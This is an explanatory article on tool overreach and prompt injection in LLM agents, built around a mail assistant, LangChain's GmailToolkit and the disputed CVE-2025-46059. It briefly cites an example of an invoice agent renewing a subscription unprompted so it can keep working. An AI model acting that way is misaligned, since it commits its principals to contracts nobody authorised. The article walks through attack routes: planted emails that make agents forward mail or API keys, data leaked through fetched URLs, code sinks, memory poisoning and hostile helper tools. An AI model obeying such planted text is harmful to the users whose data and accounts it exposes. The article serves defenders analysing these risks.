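# Tool overreach in LLM agents: how permission to read becomes power to write or run code

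## How agents use tools and what counts as overreach

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a mailbox or delete a file on its own. An agent is a program in which the model chooses actions step by step and other software carries them out. The model acts through tools, which are functions the developer lets it call, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or running a script. Tool overreach is the use of a tool for a purpose other than the one for which someone granted it. An attacker may cause it, but a model can also overreach without one. In a typical attack, an agent with permission to open email reads a message containing a stranger's instructions and carries them out with whatever other tools it has.

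### One turn of an agent

An assistant might have one tool that searches the user's mailbox, one that opens a message, and one that sends a message. The developer included the sending tool so that users could dictate replies. A user asks the assistant for a summary of the weekend's mail.

The agent's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this step: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and its parameters, and the user's request. The model returns text in a fixed format that names the search tool and gives a date range. This text is a tool call, and it has no effect on the mailbox by itself. The software parses the call and runs the named function, attaching an access token, a string that shows the mail service that the user has authorised this program. The service checks the token and returns a list of messages. The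 software adds the list to the context and calls the model again. The model then returns a call to open the first message, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a summary instead of a tool call.

OWASP, a security community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes the same loop in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, in which an agent calls a model repeatedly and uses the output of earlier calls to direct later ones. So the text a tool returns helps determine the agent's next action as well as filling in the summary.

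An agent's authority to act comes from an access token, which ordinary software attaches regardless of why the model wrote the call. A mail service, for example, can check whether the token permits sending, but not whether the user wanted this message sent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

After a few rounds of tool use, an agent's context contains text from the developer, the user, and people who have sent the user messages, and the model receives it all as one sequence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness behind indirect prompt injection to applications that combine developer instructions with third-party data in a single natural-language context and have no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), calls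 this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

Databases had a similar problem, which has a good fix. A program can send a query separately from the values a visitor typed into a form, so the database does not run those values as commands. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers label parts of the context by source and train models to give some labels precedence over others, but the labels are also input to the model, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

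Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the agent. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, describes a user who tells a chatbot to ignore its original instructions and chain tool calls to send unauthorised email. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A read channel is any route that brings text that outsiders can write into the agent's context, such as email bodies, calendar titles, web pages or files in a code repository. With a mail assistant, anyone who knows the user's email address can use this channel.

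Some web pages already contain instructions planted for LLMs, though most are crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 web crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 125,000. Site operators had planted about four fifths of them. Across this crawl and two smaller sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. In tests on a page-summarising task, 13 models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Evidently, it helps models to have cues about where a sentence came from. These low rates are a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed by writing a message for one particular assistant and trying repeatedly.

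### Where overreach begins

Suppose one of the weekend's messages contains instructions for any AI assistant that reads it to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward the results to an outside address. The model's next tool call is a search the user did not ask for, and a later call sends the results. OWASP uses nearly the same case as its worked example.

Every line in the log is in order. The send tool was on the list, the token permitted sending, and the function delivered the message to the address in the call. But the agent used the tool for the wrong purpose. The developer had provided it for replies that the user dictates, and this user had asked for a summary.

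Purpose is hard to use as a criterion because no part of the loop has to record it. The developer grants access for a class of tasks, and the user's request narrows it. A request to summarise mail clearly excludes sending any. If the user had also asked the agent to deal with anything urgent, some sending would be within the purpose, and deciding which messages qualified would require judgement about what the user meant. Forwarding private mail to a stranger would still be outside it. Anyone reporting overreach therefore has to say what the tool was for and cite the request, developer's instructions or product documentation that shows this.

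Overreach can also occur without an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the model's context. If the assistant searches for old password-reset messages and then stops, it has used the search tool for something the user did not ask for, even though no one has lost anything yet.

Three other faults can produce the same stray email, and each has a different repair.

The first is access to a tool that the developer never granted. If the assistant has no send tool and the model writes a call to one anyway, the software should find no such function and return an error. If a message still goes out, there is a fault in access control. OWASP has a separate heading, privilege compromise, for attackers who exploit weak permission management to perform unauthorised actions. Even without a send tool, though, an assistant may be able to send mail through a tool that runs scripts.

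Holding a credential broader than the task is a standing condition, so it differs from overreach, which is an event. Credential scope is the set of operations that a service permits to the holder of a given token. If an assistant only summarises mail but its token also permits sending and deleting, the scope is too wide even if nothing goes wrong. Either problem can occur without the other. If the assistant has a broad token but only the search and open tools, the model has no direct way to request a send. If users dictate replies, the token has to permit sending, and removing that permission would break the product, but the forwarded mail is still overreach.

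Overreach differs from a bug in the tool's own code, such as a search function that returns other customers' messages or a send function that passes the subject line to a command shell. A programmer fixes these bugs by changing the function. The send function in the earlier example doesn't need fixing, because it does what its description says. The distinction is less clear when a tool accepts open-ended input. OWASP classifies an extension that is meant to run one specific shell command but fails to block others as excessive functionality, though many programmers would call it an input-validation bug.

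### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write to files there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

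Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He therefore calls it a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy considers the obvious patches, such as having the compiler refuse certain file names, and finds each one inadequate because some users might legitimately send output to SYSX, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

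Much of this applies to the mail assistant. The stranger's message supplies the destination, the user's token supplies the authority, and the mail service, like Tymshare's operating system, checks only the deputy's licence. Hardy's remark about timing also applies. The compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Similarly, an early version of the assistant that could only search and open messages might have produced a misleading summary after reading the planted paragraph. Once the developer added the send tool, the same paragraph could cause the assistant to send mail to an outside address, even though the code that reads messages hadn't changed.

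The comparison is weaker when it comes to Hardy's fix, capabilities, because Tymshare's programmers knew which write served whom. One piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the user's debugging output, but the programmers had no way to tell the operating system which was which. In an agent, the same model produces the send call whether the user's sentence or the stranger's prompted it, and the call carries no record of which one did. The model cannot reliably tell on whose behalf a sentence was written. Capabilities can still limit what the assistant can reach, but an assistant with a legitimate capability to send must still choose when to use it, and the planted text can influence that choice. The compiler was also more predictable than a model. It would have overwritten the billing file every time, whereas a model may ignore a planted paragraph on nine runs and follow it on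 the tenth.

OWASP applies the term to agents more narrowly, to cases where the agent has higher privileges than its user and someone tricks it into using them, for example by getting it to run database queries that the attacker could not run directly. OWASP recommends limiting the agent's privileges and checking that the user who submitted the prompt has authority for the action. That check suits the database case, but it would let the forwarded mail through. The user is entitled to send from their own account, and the agent has no more privilege than they do. The stranger lacks that authority but submitted no prompt, so the check does not apply to them.

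### OWASP's names for the problem

Vulnerability reports often borrow their terms from OWASP, which has more than one for this problem. The older term is excessive agency, which OWASP's 2025 entry defines as "the vulnerability that enables damaging actions to be performed" when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition covers any trigger, including an invented fact or prompt injection. OWASP gives three root causes: excessive functionality (the agent has functions it does not need), excessive permissions (its credentials allow more than the task requires) and excessive autonomy (it takes high-impact actions without independent approval). In OWASP's version of the mail case, the developer wanted the agent only to read mail, but the off-the-shelf plugin could also send it. OWASP suggests using an extension that can only read mail, limiting the token to read-only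 scope, or having the user review and send each draft.

If users do dictate replies, the assistant needs both the send function and permission to send, so excessive autonomy is the only one of the three causes left. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, opens with a narrower definition, under which the model has "unnecessary or overly permissive abilities". Read strictly, that definition might not cover this assistant, even though it would still have forwarded the mail.

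According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August. The new edition weighs practitioners' opinions against thousands of recorded incidents, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency.

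Tool misuse is the newer term. OWASP's threat guide uses it for attacks that manipulate an agent into abusing its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". In one example, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. OWASP says that excessive agency covers part of this threat, but that agents bring further risks because they keep memory across sessions, chain tools together and can delegate work to other agents.

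Excessive agency is a fault in the agent's design, and tool misuse, in the threat guide's sense, is something an attacker does to the agent. Tool overreach is the agent's act, whatever the cause. The forwarded mail can count as all three. If an assistant misreads a request and emails a client without being asked, it has overreached, and OWASP would call the design that allowed this excessive agency, but it isn't tool misuse because there is no attacker. A delete function that nobody needs and the model never calls is only excessive agency.

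OWASP does not apply these distinctions consistently. Its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), includes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the causes of this risk as ambiguous prompts, over-privilege or poisoned inputs, so the category no longer requires an attacker. OWASP also classifies the same incident in different ways. An attacker slipped a destructive prompt into the repository of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it, though the prompt failed to execute as intended. OWASP's introduction to the agentic list (2025) cites the case under tool misuse, while the threat guide from the same month lists it under supply chain attacks.

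## Working out what a set of tools can do together

Forwarding the mail required one tool to read it and another to send it, and the developer had a good reason to include each. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) identifies the threat as tool calls that are authorised one at a time but together carry more permission than any single policy was meant to grant. A reviewer who checks each tool separately can therefore approve an agent that forwards private mail to a stranger.

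OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies source-sink analysis, an older security technique, to an agent's set of tools. An attacker needs both a way to influence the system (a source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). In an agent, the sources are the channels it reads from, and the sinks are the effects it can have. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the same framing for coding agents, with emails, pull requests, web pages and stale files as sources, and the shell, the network and cloud services as sinks. They also allow that a source can influence the agent by accident, without an attacker.

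### Listing the pairs

The first step is to identify the read channels. Most of them are tools, but some text enters the context without a tool call, such as files the software loads at the start of a session, notes saved from earlier sessions, and tool descriptions. A tool's name may not show that it is a read channel. For example, a tool that creates calendar events may return a list of clashing events with titles that strangers may have written.

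The next step is to list the effects, which include every tool that sends, writes, deletes, buys or runs something, and any application code that acts on the model's output. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a useful term for this column, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A send tool that waits for the user's approval has a smaller maximum completed effect than one that doesn't. But OpenAI points out that approval of the send does not undo a sensitive read or close other ways for data to leave.

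The next step is to mark each pair of a read channel and an effect where text from the channel can be in the model's context when the model writes the output that causes the effect. In the simple loop, everything the agent reads stays in the context until the session ends, so every pair qualifies, and the number of pairs is the number of channels multiplied by the number of effects. Some designs remove some of these pairs. For example, one model call might read an email and return only a date, which ordinary code checks before a second call, with an empty context, books the meeting. If the first call returns a free-text summary instead, the summary can carry planted instructions into the second call, so the pair stays on the list.

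The list of pairs is a checklist, and its length doesn't measure the probability of harm. An agent with twelve pairs is not twice as dangerous as one with six, and one pair that ends in a bank transfer may outweigh all the others. Listing the pairs is useful because when someone adds a tool, the new combinations appear as rows that somebody has to review.

### Four routes from reading to an effect

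The simplest route is through another tool in the same set. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied this route in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting applications to tools that other people publish on servers. In their example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a security conference, and one post contains instructions for AI assistants. The agent follows them, opens a local configuration file that holds API keys (secret strings that programs use to log in to services), and emails the contents to the attacker. All three tools work as intended. The attacker controls only the post and the receiving email address.

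In this pair, "post, send mail", the damage comes from the file reader used in between. It therefore helps to note beside each pair what private data and credentials the agent could pick up along the way. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, gives similar combinations, such as a database query followed by an email.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and found that an attacker could use 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) and 370 of the servers (27.2%) in such chains. Although only a small share of the tools are usable, users connect several servers at once, and a chain needs only a few suitable tools among them. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones a victim has installed.

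Planted text can also reach a code sink, a place where text produced by the model runs as a program. Usually this is a tool explicitly meant to run code, such as a Python interpreter or a shell. The attacker then has to influence only one call. The model writes a script, the software runs it, and the script can open files and contact servers without making further tool calls that a log could record. The script's powers come from the account it runs under. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning the credentials, network access and privileges that an agent inherits from its environment, and distinguishes it from the scope of the tools the agent was granted.

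The other kind of code sink does not appear in the tool list. Suppose an application asks a model for a formula to total some invoices, then passes the reply to a function that evaluates it as Python. The model makes no tool call and the developer thinks of the reply as data, but text planted in an invoice can influence what runs. To find sinks like this, someone has to read the application's code and trace where the model's output goes. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a harmful output may become an email, a transaction, a code commit, a database update or a shell command.

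A third route is a "read" call that itself discloses or changes something. To fetch a web page, the agent's software sends the page's full address to a server, and that address can include extra data. An attacker can plant text instructing the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's server with the contents of the latest email in the address. The attacker gets the email as soon as the request arrives, whatever page the server returns. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. If a chat window loads images automatically, an answer that contains an image address can send data out without a tool call.

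OpenAI reproduces an attack of this kind on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack came in an email that looked like a routine follow-up about restructuring. The email contained instructions for the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a public "profile retrieval" interface, so the disclosure looked like a lookup. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on that day's emails.

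Calls meant only to read data can also make changes. A database tool named "query" may accept any statement, including one that deletes rows, and a badly designed web service may cancel an order when someone opens a link. A developer can't tell from a tool's name whether it only reads, and has to check what the service does with the request.

The remaining route is stored text that a more trusted process later reads or runs. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a template tool that places a snippet in a scratch folder, and a later synchronisation step that merges the snippet into the configuration file of the project's automated build service, which treats the file as its own instructions. Both tools are ordinary developer utilities, and a scan of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

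Sometimes the later process is the same agent. If it keeps notes between sessions, an instruction it saved on Monday is still in its memory on Tuesday, when the user may give it a task with more access. OpenAI's enterprise guide calls this context and memory poisoning. A person can also carry out the later step, for example by sending an assistant's draft without reading it to the end.

Stored text can be read in one session or program and take effect in another, so a search for pairs within one context will miss these cases. The fix is to treat every place the agent can write to as an input to whatever reads from it, and to repeat the listing with that reader's powers.

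### GmailToolkit, pair by pair

LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, has a ready-made set of Gmail tools called GmailToolkit, which is the subject of the disputed vulnerability report CVE-2025-46059. LangChain's published source code lists five tools in the set. Three read email (search, get message and get thread), the other two create a draft and send a message, and none of them runs code.

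All three reading tools are read channels, and in the ordinary loop the agent can combine any of them with either of the two acting tools, which makes six pairs. Three pairs end in a sent message, as in the forwarded-mail attack. The other three end in a draft and are less serious, because a draft stays in the mailbox until someone sends it.

When a user signs in, the toolkit by default requests the broadest Gmail scope, which Google describes as permission to "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". No tool in the set deletes mail, so the credential allows more than the tools do. For service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, LangChain defaults to read-only access.

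Now suppose the developer adds a code runner so that the assistant can total the invoices in a mailbox. There are now three effects instead of two, and nine pairs. By default, the toolkit stores the user's access token in a local file called token.json. If the scripts can open that file, a planted email could lead to a script that takes the token and uses its previously unused delete permission to delete messages through Gmail directly.

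The obvious fix seems to be a read-only credential. It removes six of the nine pairs, because Gmail then refuses to create drafts or send messages, whatever call the model writes. LangChain's current documentation page, *Gmail toolkit integration*, shows where to set one, but its sample code requests full access and mentions the read-only scope only in a comment.

The three that end in code remain, because a Gmail credential does not restrict what a script does elsewhere. The model can still read a message and put its contents into a script, which can post them anywhere if it has network access. A user who sees "read-only" on Google's consent screen could therefore badly misjudge what the agent can do, even though the label is accurate for Gmail.

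A web-fetching tool causes a similar problem. It brings in text from outsiders and can also send data out, so it counts in both columns.

| Tools | Gmail credential | Read channels | Working effects | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Gmail tools | Full | 3 | Draft, send | 6 |
| Five Gmail tools | Read-only | 3 | None | 0 |
| Gmail tools and code runner | Full | 3 | Draft, send, run code | 9 |
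| Gmail tools and code runner | Read-only | 3 | Run code | 3 |
| Gmail tools and web fetcher | Full | 4 | Draft, send, web request | 12 |
| Gmail tools and web fetcher | Read-only | 4 | Web request | 4 |

The count of zero holds only if the chat window doesn't load images from the agent's answers and nothing else acts on the agent's output. In rows with a code runner, the runner counts only as an effect, but if its scripts can download web pages, their output is another read channel. Conversely, a code runner with no network, no secrets and no files that outlast the run may have no effect outside the context. Isolating the code can therefore remove pairs that would remain with a narrower Gmail credential.

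### When one of the tools is hostile

In the attacks described so far, the attacker supplied only text and none of the tools were malicious. In *Les Dissonances*, a study for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues looked at attackers who supply a tool. They argue that this is realistic because developers import tools in bundles, often from community repositories with little vetting. One of their examples is GmailToolkit, whose five tools all load with a single call.

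An attacker can get agents to call a hostile tool by presenting it as a helper for a popular one. LangChain has a financial news tool that takes a company's stock ticker as input. Li and colleagues wrote a second tool that claimed to convert company names to tickers, and agents called it just before the news tool, even though the model already knew the tickers. Such a tool can harvest data by declaring an input field described as, say, the user's current address, which the model then fills in from the context. It can also corrupt results. In one demonstration, a supposed "validator" raised the stock prices in the results by 10%.

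To test this at scale, Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each target tool, a model (GPT-4o) wrote suitable tasks and two hostile helper tools, one meant to run before the target and one after. Chord then gave a fresh agent five tasks with each helper. If a helper succeeded in fewer than three of the five, Chord could rewrite its description and try again. A target counted as vulnerable if the agent called either helper in at least one of five rounds.

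By that standard, 50 of 66 tools (75%) were vulnerable: 27 of 37 from LangChain and 23 of 29 from LlamaIndex, another agent framework. Harvesting worked at least once against 48 tools and polluting against 45. The paper's introduction gives these as 72% and 68% of the hijacked tools, but the counts match those percentages only as shares of all 66 tools.

The threshold of one success in five is low, but the typical result was well above it. Among the vulnerable tools in both frameworks, the median success rate was 100% for helpers that ran before the target. For helpers that ran afterwards, it was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. The sample is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Li and colleagues collected 281 tools but tested only the 66 they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment such as an online store, so the 75% figure may not hold for the rest.

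"Vulnerable" is also a slightly misleading word here. The target tools had no bug, and their programmers could hardly have prevented the attack, because the flaw is in how the agent chooses tools. The figure doesn't measure how often an attack using text planted in an email would succeed. Someone who cites it in a report about GmailToolkit would need to explain how a hostile tool got into the set.

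Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with four published defences and ten of the hijacked tools. Agents called the hostile helpers meant to run before the target 78% of the time without a defence and between 60% and 77% of the time with one. None of the four defences made harvesting from that position less successful. Li and colleagues say these defences look for text that is out of place, whereas a hostile helper's text fits the task.

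Weaker models were harder to hijack. With the helper placed before the target, the attack's average success rate was 75% for GPT-4o, 58% for GPT-OSS-120B and 26% for Llama-4-Scout. Li and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes a model more susceptible, because the model can infer why the helper would be useful. Three models are weak evidence for a trend. The attack often failed on Llama-4-Scout because the model wrote invalid tool calls, and Chord had used GPT-4o to generate the helpers, which may have suited them to that model. All three models are also well behind the current frontier.

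In the pair count, a third-party tool can count as both a read channel and an effect, even if its stated purpose is only to tidy up an input. It is a read channel because the model reads its description. Li and colleagues show that a toolkit can load descriptions from a remote server while it runs, so the model may receive different text from what a reviewer approved. The tool is also an effect because whatever the model writes in its input fields goes to the tool's maker. Adding one such helper to the five Gmail tools gives four read channels and three effects, which makes twelve pairs, the same number as adding a web fetcher.

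### Two shortcuts, tested on the same tools

A developer comparing designs can check each one for the "lethal trifecta", which is faster than listing every pair of tools. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the trifecta in June 2025. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can trick it into handing over the data. Willison doubts that any filter will stop such attacks reliably, so he advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once.

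Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously, and its actions need human approval or some other reliable check. The important additions to the trifecta are "sensitive systems" in B and "change state" in C.

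With its default credential, GmailToolkit fails both tests because the mailbox is private, strangers can send mail to it, and the agent can send mail. For an almost identical agent, Email-Bot, Meta suggests several ways to remove one of these properties. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Filtering by sender protects this toolkit less than it sounds, because a trusted colleague's reply may quote a stranger's message in full.

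The agent passes both tests when it has a read-only credential and no code runner, which matches the zero in the table. Both tests depend on the same assumption about images and links in the agent's answers.

The trifecta and Meta's rule can give different results once the read-only version has a code runner. If scripts can reach the network, the trifecta is complete and a developer would spot the problem. Without network access it is incomplete, yet a planted email could still lead to a script that deletes the user's files. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's rule because it includes changes of state. Under that rule, code that can alter the user's files counts as C, with or without a network, so this agent has all three properties.

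The Rule of Two is harder to apply when an agent has no obvious private data, such as a mailbox. For example, an agent might summarise public web pages and be able to run code on a developer's laptop. It has untrustworthy input and can change state, but a developer might say it has no private data. Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", and Willison objected that untrusted input plus the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private-data property (B) also covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

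The laptop is a sensitive system under Ayzenberg's reading, so the agent fails the test, which seems right. But the result depends on how the developer interprets B. A developer who takes B to mean customer records will pass an agent that lets a web page run code on the developer's own machine.

Both tests can give the wrong answer if a developer overlooks a code sink. The invoice application from earlier has private data and untrusted input but no tool that sends or changes anything, so it appears to have only two of the three properties. The function that evaluates the model's formula supplies the third. To find that function, a developer has to read the application's code before applying either test.

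Stored text also complicates the Rule of Two, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday without access to anything private and saves some notes. On Tuesday, it opens those notes in a new session with access to company systems. Each session appears to have two properties, but Monday's web pages can influence Tuesday's actions, so the developer has to count the notes as untrustworthy input even though the agent wrote them. Meta also allows an agent to switch properties within a session, for instance by browsing first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The web text is still in the context after the switch, so the design is safe only if the agent can't send or change anything from then on.

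Meta notes that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and neither does a list of dangerous pairs. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. A reviewer who looked only for dangerous pairs could miss this case because no attacker planted anything. The payment tool would still appear in the list of effects, so that list needs its own review, even for an agent that reads nothing from outsiders.

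## CVE-2025-46059: the LangChain GmailToolkit report and the dispute over it

An agent with only GmailToolkit's five mail tools can send mail for an attacker but cannot run a program. But according to CVE-2025-46059, a public vulnerability record from July 2025, a crafted email can lead to code execution through the toolkit. LangChain disputes this. Anyone whose security scanner flags the CVE has to decide whether it applies to their own agent, and the record omits most of the information they need.

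### The record and its gaps

A CVE record is a numbered public entry for a security flaw, which lets suppliers, customers and scanning tools refer to the flaw by the same number. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the numbering programme, reserved this number on 22 April 2025 and published the entry on 29 July. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), the GmailToolkit component of "langchain-ai v0.3.51" has an indirect prompt injection vulnerability that lets an attacker execute arbitrary code by sending an email.

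MITRE updated the record on 3 August, and it now has a "disputed" tag and a note with LangChain's reason. LangChain says the code execution came from user-written code that did not follow LangChain's security practices. The tag means only that the parties disagree, and MITRE does not decide who is right.

The record's vendor, product and affected version fields all contain "n/a". The record links to four pages: the reporter's write-up, issue 30833 in LangChain's main code repository, a comment on issue 217 in the langchain-community repository, and LangChain's security policy. The demonstration is presumably in the write-up or issue 30833, and the supplier's reasoning in the comment. None of the databases that copied the record reproduces the contents of these pages, so their readers can't find out which application the reporter attacked or which line of it ran the attacker's code.

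CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment on the day of publication and noted that a proof of concept existed. That doesn't mean anyone at CISA repeated the proof of concept, and the assessment doesn't describe what else the test application contained.

The reporter probably contacted LangChain before MITRE reserved the CVE number. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) in a single sequence. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langchain langchain-core==0.3.52* lists pull request 30834 in a release from 15 April 2025, so issue 30833 probably dates from that day or earlier. If so, LangChain had known about the report for more than three months when MITRE published the CVE. The numbering doesn't show what the two sides discussed in the meantime.

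Other databases copied the entry within hours, and some never added the dispute. The Linux vendor Red Hat opened a ticket the same afternoon and last changed it the next day, so *Bug 2384249 (CVE-2025-46059)* (2025) has only the original claim. GitHub published its own advisory half an hour after Red Hat's ticket. GitHub modified the advisory on 4 August, according to *ghsa-3g6x-vq45-v2jv* (2025), a copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. The advisory links to the comment on issue 217, but its description still doesn't mention the dispute. GitHub rates the flaw critical, names no affected package and marks the advisory as unreviewed.

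### The version number

"langchain-ai" is the name of LangChain's organisation on GitHub, not an installable package. Developers install LangChain as a family of packages, each with its own version number, so the version the reporter gave is the best clue to which package they meant.

The version number fits langchain-core, which holds the basic building blocks that the other packages share. LangChain (2026) dates langchain-core 0.3.51 to 4 April 2025 and 0.3.52 to eleven days later. On 4 April, the main package, langchain, was at 0.3.23, and its 0.3 series ended at 0.3.28. The langchain-community package, which collects connections to other companies' services, was at 0.3.21, and its 0.3 series ended at 0.3.31, according to LangChain.

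But GmailToolkit isn't in langchain-core. One copy is in langchain-community, and LangChain's documentation directs developers to another in langchain-google-community. The reporter most likely had all three packages installed and gave the version number of langchain-core, which the other two share.

Red Hat mistakenly filed its ticket under langchain-core, which could mislead anyone who relies on automated alerts. Both langchain and langchain-community depend on that package, so a scanner that uses Red Hat's label could raise an alert for an application that has never connected to a mailbox. A developer might also upgrade to langchain-core 0.3.52 and assume the problem is fixed, but none of the changes NewReleases lists for that version concerns Gmail, and Red Hat's ticket lists no fixed version.

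A wrong version number is a reason to distrust the alert, but the flaw could still be real. Whether it is depends on the steps that lead from the email to the code running.

### From an email to running code

The attacker first needs to get text in front of the model, which the published code allows. According to the description LangChain gives the model, the toolkit's message-reading tool returns an email's body, subject, sender and a short preview.

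The model then has to follow the planted instructions. No public entry for this CVE includes the model's name or the attack's success rate. Indirect prompt injection works against email agents in general, but how often varies widely with the model and the attacker's effort. This step is therefore plausible, but its probability is unknown.

Next, the model has to produce something that a program will run, such as a script or a formula. Finally, some part of the application has to run it. The toolkit class that LangChain publishes doesn't do this last step. It does little more than connect to Gmail and provide the five mail tools. The reporter may have tested an older version, which could have contained code that runs the model's output, but nobody has claimed that it did. In its reply, the supplier attributes the execution to code the user wrote.

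So the application in the demonstration very probably had its own code sink. The record doesn't show whether this was a tool for running Python or a less visible sink like the one in the invoice application.

Another description of the same CVE doesn't mention code execution. *Security Vulnerability*, a user's post on LangChain's forum, asks the company to look into the flaw and quotes a description that appears to come from Black Duck, a company that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to that description, a planted email could lead the agent to forward the victim's mail or send messages on their behalf. This account is second-hand, but it fits the toolkit much better than code execution does.

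The dispute over CVE-2025-46059 involves two claims. The first, that a planted email can make the agent misuse the mailbox, follows from the tools the toolkit provides. The second, that a planted email can run code, requires a component the toolkit doesn't have. MITRE's record contains only the code-execution claim.

### How the scores came out at 9.8 and 8.3

CISA scored the flaw at 9.8 out of 10 on 29 July, before the dispute appeared, through a programme that adds missing details to CVE records. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* gives a preliminary score of 8.3. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has never scored the flaw. Its *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025), last modified in June 2026, still has no NVD assessment, and Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists the flaw's NVD status as "Deferred".

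CISA and Red Hat both used CVSS 3.1, a scoring system from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. A scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and each answer has a fixed numerical value or selects a version of the formula. Four of the questions are about how hard the attack is, and CISA and Red Hat answered them identically. The attacker works over a network (0.85), the attack has low complexity (0.77), and it requires no privileges (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85). The formula multiplies these values by a constant:

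Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Three more questions concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether the attacker can read data, change it, or stop the system from working. A high impact counts as 0.56 and a low one as 0.22. CISA chose "high" for all three. The formula first combines them, then multiplies by another constant:

Combined damage = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915

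Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.87

Adding the exploitability of 3.89 gives 9.76, and CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.8.

Red Hat chose "low" for all three kinds of damage, which lowers the combined figure to 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.525. It answered the remaining question, about scope, differently too. A "changed" scope means that the attack can harm something beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary, and it brings in a different impact formula:

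Impact = 7.52 × (0.525 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.525 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 3.73

With a changed scope, the formula also multiplies the total by 1.08. That gives 1.08 × (3.73 + 3.89) ≈ 8.23, which rounds up to 8.3.

Red Hat doesn't explain its choices. Rating the scope as changed is defensible if the vulnerable component is a mail toolkit and the damage is to the program that uses it. The "Low" damage rating is harder to understand, because Red Hat describes code execution in the running Python application, and an attacker who can run code there can usually read and change whatever the application can. CISA's choices fit MITRE's record of the claim better.

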